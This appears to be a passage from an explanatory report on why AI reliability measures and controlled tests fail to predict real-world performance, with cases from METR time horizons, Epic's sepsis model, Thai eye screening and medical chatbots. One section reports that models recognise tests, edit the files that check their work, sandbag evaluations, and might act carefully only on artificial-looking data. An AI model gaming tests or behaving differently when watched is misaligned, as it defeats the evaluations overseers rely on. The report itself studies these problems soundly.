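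None of the twelve measures is a failure rate like those aviation engineers use, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Calculating such a rate requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents have none of these yet, and offer their measures for comparing agents in the meantime.

### Does enough capability make these measures redundant?

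Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring reliability separately from accuracy still adds information, because current models are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks. They accept that reliability would follow from perfect accuracy, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and would be perfectly calibrated if it always reported complete confidence.

The formula for outcome consistency shows how far each side is right. An agent with an average accuracy of 60% can have an outcome consistency from 0.04, if it has a 60% chance of success on every task, to 1, if it always solves the same 60% of tasks. The range narrows to 0.64 to 1 at 90% accuracy, and to 0.96 to 1 at 99%. Measuring consistency separately therefore tells a buyer much less about an excellent agent than about a mediocre one.

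Rabanser and colleagues add that perfect accuracy will stay out of reach because developers keep making harder benchmarks. This is true of research, but accuracy on a fixed job, such as handling an airline's refunds, could approach 100%. Their stronger point is that a model can solve every task as worded in the benchmark and still fail when a customer words it differently, so robustness needs to be tested even after a perfect score. High accuracy also doesn't limit the damage from the failures that remain.

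They also concede that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming program would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method and tracks the results. The tasks mainly involve programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of them. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The *50% horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the *80% horizon*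 is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

On METR's original set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to a forum comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, which relays METR's report on the model. The curve has this form:

Odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^b

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and b is the steepness of the curve. The two published horizons for GPT-5 imply that b is about 0.8. The other lengths in the table follow from the same curve.

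| Required chance of success | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute |

The bottom row is extrapolated from the curve, not measured. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Part of the difference between the horizons comes from errors that build up. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Real agents may do worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes agents that lose track of the goal during long tasks, reread the same files and repeat commands that have already failed.

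Accumulating errors explain only part of the difference between the 50% and 80% horizons. If every minute of a task carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured 80% horizon is shorter, at 25 minutes, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine, and a model that can do some three-hour tasks fails some 20-minute ones.

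METR's own breakdown supports this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks was therefore at least 0.67, whereas a model with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0. So GPT-5 was more like Agent A than Agent B near its 50% horizon. A manager who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those, but couldn't identify them by their length.

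### The latest horizons and their uncertainty

METR's original tasks no longer measure the newest models precisely. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would take to complete them. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

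The result also depends on the statistical model. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A small change in a model's success rate could therefore move an 80% horizon in that range, such as GPT-5's, by many minutes.

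*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is probably the 50% horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time. If so, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time will be much shorter.

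The update also included work that requires judgement, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most of the tasks used to measure time horizons have answers that a computer can check, so a long horizon is poor evidence that a model can replace human judgement on tasks without such a check.

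Figures from everyday work inside AI companies are also lower. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) states that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The type of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

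Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with about four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. But Naam puts the gap at 33 times after extending METR's trend to current models, so differences in expertise would not account for all of it. An employer deciding what to delegate should give more weight to the Google and OpenAI figures, although they are rough, because they come from tasks that somebody needed done.

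### How consistent are people?

A clerk might not score any higher than 0.64 on outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues tested only models, so their results include no human comparison. METR does time people, but it uses only their successful attempts, so a "two-hour task" is one that took about two hours for those who completed it. The scale does not show how many professionals failed. If a third of them did, a model that succeeds half the time would be much closer to human performance than if they had all succeeded.

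Consistency is harder to measure in people than in machines, because a clerk who sees the same claim five times in a day will remember her first decision. Researchers who study doctors sometimes avoid this problem by showing them the same scan again weeks later, and an airline could similarly mix old claims in with new ones.

It would also have to decide whether to test one clerk or the whole department. Suppose each clerk always decides a given claim the same way, but one clerk in ten decides it wrongly. Each clerk then has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. But a customer who reaches a random clerk has a 90% chance of a correct decision, so the department scores 0.64, the same as Agent B.

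## Why do systems that pass controlled tests fail on new inputs?

Developers usually hold back some of their examples for testing. A good score on these shows only how well a system handles further examples from the same source, and a different hospital, camera or year is a different source. For example, an airline can test an agent repeatedly on last year's refund claims, but next month's claims will be new. The test may also measure the wrong thing.

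### A hospital alarm that did worse than its maker claimed

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat them early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with software for patient records, released a program called the Epic Sepsis Model. It recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk score reaches a set limit. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

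*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis prediction program on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the program raised an alert in 843 of them and missed the other 1,709. It also raised alerts in 6,128 stays without sepsis, so only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Most of the 843 received antibiotics on time anyway. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

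Researchers often summarise the performance of such a program by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

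### Why rare conditions produce so many false alarms

Flaws in the program don't explain all of the 12%. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the people who have a disease (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (90% specificity). A developer tests it on 1,000 people, half of whom are ill. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 people, only ten of whom are ill.

| | Test (half are ill) | Clinic (one in a hundred is ill) |
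|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Healthy people flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 8% |
| Share of all answers that are right | 90% | 90% |

The detector works exactly as well in both places. But the clinic has 990 healthy people, and a tenth of them is far more than nine tenths of ten. The general formula, where p is the share of people who are ill, is:

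Share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Testing on equal numbers of ill and healthy people is reasonable, because a random sample of 1,000 would contain too few ill people to measure sensitivity. But developers would be wrong to expect the 90% in the third row to hold in the clinic.

About 7% of hospital stays at Michigan involved sepsis. At that rate, a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have been right in 39% of its alarms. Epic's program, with a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, was right in only 12%, both because sepsis was rare and because the program was poor at picking out the patients who had it. If half of the patients had had sepsis, about 66% of its alarms would have been right.

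### Different patients, different data

Distribution shift is a more likely reason than the rarity of sepsis for the AUC being lower than Epic's. Michigan's patients may have differed from those in Epic's data. Rarity doesn't affect AUC, because AUC compares one patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The June 2026 study *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside checks of Epic's first program found AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a later comparison of hospitals found lower performance where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

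A shift of this kind can do harm in two ways. First, the new hospital may have more of the patients on whom the program always made more errors, such as people with several illnesses. The program's overall score then falls even though its accuracy on each type of patient is unchanged. Second, the same sign may mean something different. A low white cell count can point to sepsis, but on a cancer ward it is often an effect of chemotherapy. A program trained on general patients would raise false alarms there until somebody retrained it.

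The mathematical theory of learning offers some protection against a shift, but not much. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe the usual form of guarantee:

|accuracy on old data − accuracy on new data| ≤ distance between the two sources

One common measure of the distance between two data sources is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one set of inputs. If the distance is 0.2, a program that scores 95% on the old data will score at least 75% on the new. But if a computer can always tell which of two cameras took a picture, the distance is 1, and the guarantee no longer limits how far accuracy can fall. Real sources are often that easy to tell apart, so engineers have to measure the effect of a shift instead of calculating it.

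### Learning the wrong cue

A model that learns from examples will use any cue that helps it get them right. Suppose that 95% of the pedestrians in a carmaker's training pictures are on striped crossings, and that the pictures without pedestrians hardly ever show a crossing. A model that detects only stripes will find 95% of the pedestrians in a test drawn from the same pictures, but none on a country lane without crossings. Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data and fails on inputs where it doesn't.

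Epic's first program may have had a similar fault. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the program's use of antibiotics as a predictor among the possible reasons for its poor results. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an order is a good sign that the patient will turn out to have sepsis. A program that raises its score after the order therefore seems to predict well when tested on old records, but on the ward it alerts doctors to a condition they have already begun to treat.

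Researchers can test for this shortcut by ignoring every score that comes after a doctor has acted. The 2021 Michigan study did this, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and that may partly explain why its figures differ from Epic's. The 2026 study made a similar check at four American health systems, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a bacterial culture or lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The first version of the program did not maintain its performance under this check, but the second version did, with its AUC falling by only 0.01 to 0.03.

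### What became of the sepsis program

Epic released that second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and Epic can adjust it to a hospital's own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions of the sepsis program on 227,091 hospital visits. The second version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. To compare the four health systems fairly, they set the alarm threshold at each so that the program caught 60% of sepsis cases.

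| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Alarms that were right | Alarm limit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 35 |

The program was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alarms was correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common. The last column shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. With Emory's limit of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

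These figures still slightly overstate the program's performance. It cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompted those orders could help a patient meet the definition and then be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. All four systems had adjusted the program to their own patients, and the study doesn't show how it performs without that step. The study also didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

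### Equal scores, different rules

Two programs may score the same on every test their makers ran, yet behave differently on a hospital's own patients. For example, in microscope slides from one laboratory, tumour tissue might be both darker and more irregular in shape than healthy tissue. One program could learn to identify tumours by darkness and another by shape, and both would score 95%. On slides from a second laboratory that uses a paler stain, the program that relies on darkness could miss tumours that the other detects.

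D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and the test leave open which of several rules a model should learn, so the rule it does learn can depend on accidents such as the random numbers that start its training. More test slides from the first laboratory wouldn't help, because darkness and shape go together in all of them.

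Miller and colleagues trained many models to find breast cancer in small patches of tissue from several hospitals, then tested them on patches from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Among models that were right 95% of the time on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than chance. The range stayed wide when the researchers averaged ten runs of each model, so chance differences between training runs did not explain all of it. Training on artificially varied copies of the patches narrowed the range considerably but did not remove it.

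A buyer who had seen only the 95% could not have told the good models from the useless ones. A few hundred labelled patches from the new hospital would have been enough to tell them apart.

### When the old score does predict the new one

The cancer slides were an exception in that study. *Accuracy on the Line* is better known for finding that, for most of the shifts it examined, the models that did best on the original test also did best on the new data. The researchers tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the original test against its accuracy on the new data, using a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%. The points usually fell close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

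| Original data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small everyday pictures (CIFAR-10) | A fresh set collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A fresh set collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region only | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models with earlier training on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.88 |
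| Wildlife cameras, models without it | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.54 |

Models can still lose accuracy on new data when their old and new scores fall on a straight line. On the fresh sets, small differences in how people had collected the pictures lowered accuracy substantially. If the line shifts every model down by half a unit on the stretched scale, a model with 90% on the old test would score 78% on the new data, one with 95% would score 87%, and one with 99% would score 97%. Improving the old score from 90% to 99% therefore cuts the loss from twelve points to two, which is a strong argument for simply building more accurate models.

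The study itself found some cases where this regularity was weak, including the cancer slides, one way of dividing up the wildlife pictures, and some artificial changes such as random noise, although fog gave a nearly perfect line. Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the noise result. Noise changes how the values of different pixels vary together, and in their simplified mathematical model this weakens the link between the two scores.

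The trend line is also most useful when the models differ widely. Among the speech recognisers tested by de Oliveira and colleagues, the old and small QuartzNet came last on both clean and noisy speech, as the trend would predict. But Whisper beat Parakeet on clean speech and lost to it in noise. The trend is therefore little help in choosing between two leading systems whose scores are nearly equal. The same is true of more recent image models. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that models with similar top scores on ImageNet-C, whose distortions were no longer novel, scored very differently on LAION-C.

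Miller and colleagues could draw their line because they had labelled pictures from both sources and had run hundreds of models on them. A hospital that is the first to try a program on its own patients has no such line. If it labels enough of its cases to draw one, it can use those cases to measure the program's accuracy directly.

### Leaked questions and misnamed abilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, uses the term *evaluation gap* for the failure of tests before release to predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in practice. The report concerns general-purpose systems such as chatbots and office agents. It gives three causes for the gap: many benchmarks don't accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure, benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and nobody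 can foresee every way in which a system might fail.

A test score can mislead if the model has already seen the questions. Language models learn from text collected from the web, where many benchmarks are published with their answers. Suppose 30 of a test's 100 questions were in the training text, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 70% of the rest. It scores 79%, but a company that gives it new questions like these would get about 70%. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, warn that psychological tests written for people are especially exposed to this problem because each contains few questions. If a test uses stories to check whether a model can work out what another person believes, the model might pass by matching each story to similar ones in its training text.

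A new test made in the same way as the old one can expose such leaks, because a model that had memorised the old questions would do worse on the new ones than its old score suggests. The scores of the 1,060 older image models in the first row of the table lie so close to one line that few of them can have gained much from memorising the original test. But those models were trained mainly on one fixed set of pictures, so we can infer little from this result about language models trained on much of the web. The developers of such models often disclose little about the training data.

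Even unseen questions can test the wrong ability. In a multiple-choice test, a model may find the right option by eliminating badly worded ones, which doesn't help when a customer asks an open question. A similar doubt applies to Epic's figures, because the company defined sepsis by the codes that hospitals use for billing. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers called this definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but added that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 may therefore have correctly measured how well the tool predicted which patients the hospital would later bill for sepsis.

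Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which the test missed a large change in behaviour. Researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more sympathetic. The warmer versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as agreeing with false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were about the same as those of the more reliable models, so a developer who checked only the benchmark would have released them without noticing. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still produced some unsafe or ambiguous medical answers across more than 300,000 real conversations. (How people phrase their questions and what they do with the answers can make matters better or worse.)

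### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Unlike a crash barrier, which performs the same in a laboratory as on a road, a language model may behave differently in tests than in real use. An airline's test might use customers called Jane Doe, round sums of money and a database with only ten bookings. A model trained on many such exercises can pick up on these details, and its behaviour may depend on them. It could check every fare rule when the data look artificial and skip the check when they look real. Its average test score would then overstate how well it serves real customers.

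Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. For example, a programming agent might pass by editing the file that checks its work instead of fixing the program. Scores can also be too low, because in some experiments models did worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Bengio and colleagues caution that behaviour observed in experiments may not carry over to real use. There is not yet good evidence of how often such behaviour distorts reliability scores for ordinary office work.

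A model that recognises when it is being tested is harder to correct for than a leaked question. An airline could remove the obvious clues by testing its claims agent on copies of real bookings, and then compare the agent's error rate with the rate in a sample of its live decisions. If the two differ, the airline still has to work out whether the model recognised the test or the live claims were harder.

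### Matching abilities to jobs

A more ambitious response to the evaluation gap is to infer which abilities a system has, instead of asking whether it passed a test. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete clears 85% of her attempts tells us little without the heights, but if we know she reliably clears two metres and no more, we can predict that she will fail at three.

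The researchers first listed 18 mental abilities, such as language, planning and working memory, and wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of each a test question demands. Two language models then rated about 19,500 questions from published benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities, attention and remembering to do something later, because the models' ratings of them hardly agreed. They merged the other 16 into eight groups, since questions that demand one ability in a group usually demand the rest.

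A statistical model then works backwards from the questions that a system got right. For each ability it calculates a margin:

Margin = the system's ability − the question's demand

The chance of a correct answer depends on all the margins, but most on the lowest one. A student who is excellent at arithmetic still fails a word problem she can't read. Fitting the model means finding the ability levels that best explain the system's whole pattern of right and wrong answers.

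The comparison also used ratings from 410 employees in six kinds of work, who chose the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the abilities it needs. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability levels, weighted by these points. Six models from Google and OpenAI, several of them small or old, had similar ability profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects.

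Nobody has yet shown that these profiles predict performance at work. Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had set, and it correctly picked the more suitable of two systems about 90% of the time. But the same equations generated and analysed the simulated answers, so this result shows that the calculation works, not that real systems fail in the way the equations assume. They leave testing on real tasks to future work and recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to pilot, not to replace the pilot.

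The suitability score also doesn't show whether a system reaches the minimum level of each ability that a job requires, because the employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the work demands. If a refund desk needs language and planning equally, a system with level 4 in language and level 2 in planning gets the same score as one with level 3 in both, although the first may write polite letters but cancel the wrong booking.

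Leaked benchmark questions would inflate the profile just as they inflate an ordinary score. After the merging, no questions reached the top level of demand on any ability and few reached the level below it, so the method has the least data on the most demanding work.

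## Why do results change when people use the system?

Suppose software detects an eye disease in 95% of the clear photographs that show it. A clinic can get clear photographs of only 80% of its patients, and only 70% of the patients the software flags travel to a hospital for treatment. Of 100 patients with the disease, 80 have a clear photograph, the software flags 76, and 53 receive treatment. The software's mistakes account for four of the 47 who go untreated.

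Developers usually test the model alone, but a clinic uses it with a person, in a room, as part of a routine. Some of the loss in performance comes from distribution shift, such as darker photographs in a new clinic, but some would remain even if the model never made a mistake. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy when tested alone did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help. In another study, software developers believed AI was making them more productive, but it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks.

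### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and screening can catch the damage before the patient loses sight. Thailand had about 1,500 eye doctors for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, or one for every 3,000. Nurses therefore photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the pictures to an eye doctor (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). Software could give an answer while the patient was still in the clinic.

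The software had already done well in a controlled test. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All of these photographs were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess, but nurses in a clinic also have to deal with ungradable ones.

Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics that used such a system. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. Lighting, image quality and internet connections strongly affected how useful the system was. Clinics with limited resources could not always meet its minimum standard for photographs.

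Rejecting a blurred photograph avoids a wrong "healthy" result, which could lead to someone losing her sight, but it leaves the patient without an answer. Suppose that 20 patients with the disease have blurred photographs, and that the software would detect the disease in 12 of them if it accepted the pictures. If it rejects the pictures and all 20 patients see a specialist, rejection is better. If only half of them can make the journey, just ten cases are found, although eight people avoid false reassurance. The right threshold for rejecting photographs depends on how easily those patients can reach a doctor, which the developer can't learn from the photographs.

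A slow connection doesn't change the software's accuracy, but it may force a clinic to screen fewer people. If each upload adds a minute and the clinic sees 150 patients in a day, the nurses lose two and a half hours.

The model seems to have remained accurate in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate at identifying retinopathy that threatened a patient's sight. A retina specialist checked every image as a safety measure, so the study doesn't show how patients would have fared without that check. Nearly a third of the patients were referred, but this total combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable photographs. A clinic that wanted to reduce unnecessary referrals would need to count these separately, because a darker room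 might prevent some of those caused by bad photographs.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

A conversation can lose information that a written test supplies. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. The people who used them did no better than a control group that relied on its usual methods.

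Out of 100 scenarios, then, the models alone got about five wrong, and about 60 more went wrong when people used them. These figures don't show what caused the extra failures. A user might leave out a key symptom, so that the model gives a reasonable answer to an incomplete question. In that case, the model needs to ask better questions. Or the model might list four conditions, including the right one, and the user might choose another, in which case the model needs to give clearer answers.

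Users shouldn't be blamed for leaving things out, because doctors don't expect patients to know which facts matter. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors read the referral letters of 80 new patients and asked about their symptoms and history. The diagnosis they made at that point matched the one they finally accepted in 66 cases. A benchmark that supplies a complete case description doesn't test whether a system can gather that information.

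Hua and colleagues tested newer models on this task in July 2026. They wrote four cases, most of which open with a short, harmless-sounding message. In one, a vomiting patient suspects food poisoning and only later mentions taking insulin and skipping a dose, which suggests a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers ran each case once on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

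| What the model did | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked about long-term illness or medicines when the patient first mentioned vomiting | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan, such as sleeping it off | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
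| Wrote a summary for the patient to give a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

With the instruction, the models put questions before advice, but two of the three still left out the question about the most important fact in the vomiting case. Most models corrected a dangerous plan once the patient revealed it, so the greater risk is to a patient who reads the advice about bland food and closes the chat without mentioning the plan.

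This was a small demonstration with scripted patients, and there seems to be no randomised repeat of Bean and colleagues' study with newer models. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly, so the 34.5% may not apply to them. But a higher score on written cases would not show that the problem is solved, since the older models already scored 94.9% on those.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the urgency of 17 scenarios. The models scored 63.6% in an exam-style format and 70.1% when the messages were written as a patient might write them. The study followed up an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. Hua and colleagues report that the product advised waiting 24 to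 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies in that evaluation. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms in borderline cases, it was also more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care. Patient-style messages remove one artificial obstacle from the test, but real patients still decide what to mention and whom to believe.

### The study of 307,038 calls

Bengio and colleagues cite *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) for unsafe answers in more than 300,000 "real interactions". The study's own abstract is much more favourable and does not describe the callers as patients. Bhimani reports that 6,234 American clinicians, nearly all nurses, evaluated 307,038 calls with an AI agent. The agent handles patient education, follow-up calls and administration, but doesn't diagnose.

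The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in the fourth. Advice that might cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.07% over successive versions. Advice that raised concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to 0.00%. The agent made errors, as Bengio and colleagues say, but the study presents its results as evidence that testing and correction made it safer.

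Bhimani is chief medical officer of Hippocratic AI, the company that makes the agent, so an independent evaluation would carry more weight. The results also depend on who made the calls. A nurse who plays a patient knows which symptoms are important and will probably mention them. If the clinicians made the calls themselves, the results measure how well the agent answers people who explain themselves clearly, which was the easy part in Bean and colleagues' study.

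### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Recruiting hundreds of people to test every new version of a product is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to simulate the user. In τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used to measure reliability, a language model simulates the airline customers. Some tests of medical programs use the same method. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a program that guides patients through 100 medical flowcharts. It followed the charts correctly 99.1% of the time, but the 37,200 test conversations were simulated.

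Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people. The people and 31 simulators gave the same AI agent the same 165 airline and shop tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some. A company that relied on the highest figure would expect the agent to fail 22% of customers, but it failed 36% of the time with people.

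The simulators were too easy to deal with. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, whereas a simulator often gives the full name, email address, order number and date in its first message. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o playing the customer.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
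| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |

Using a more capable model to play the customer doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulators resemble people, out of 100, by combining several measures of behaviour, task success and feedback. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small trial, the researchers told one model to behave more like the customers they had observed. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

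Simulated results can also be too high or too low. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Such errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose people succeed on 60% of moderate tasks and 30% of hard ones, while a simulator succeeds on 75% and 15%. With equal numbers of each, both average 45%, although the simulator is off by 15 points on each kind. The simulators were also poorer substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for others, so a company could overlook a problem that mainly affects those customers.

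Some evidence supports simulation. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulators with profiles of individual users ranked AI assistants for mathematics tutoring and document writing in nearly the same order as people did. A developer can use a correct ranking to choose the better of two versions, but a hospital needs to know how often the chosen version will fail its patients, which a ranking doesn't show.

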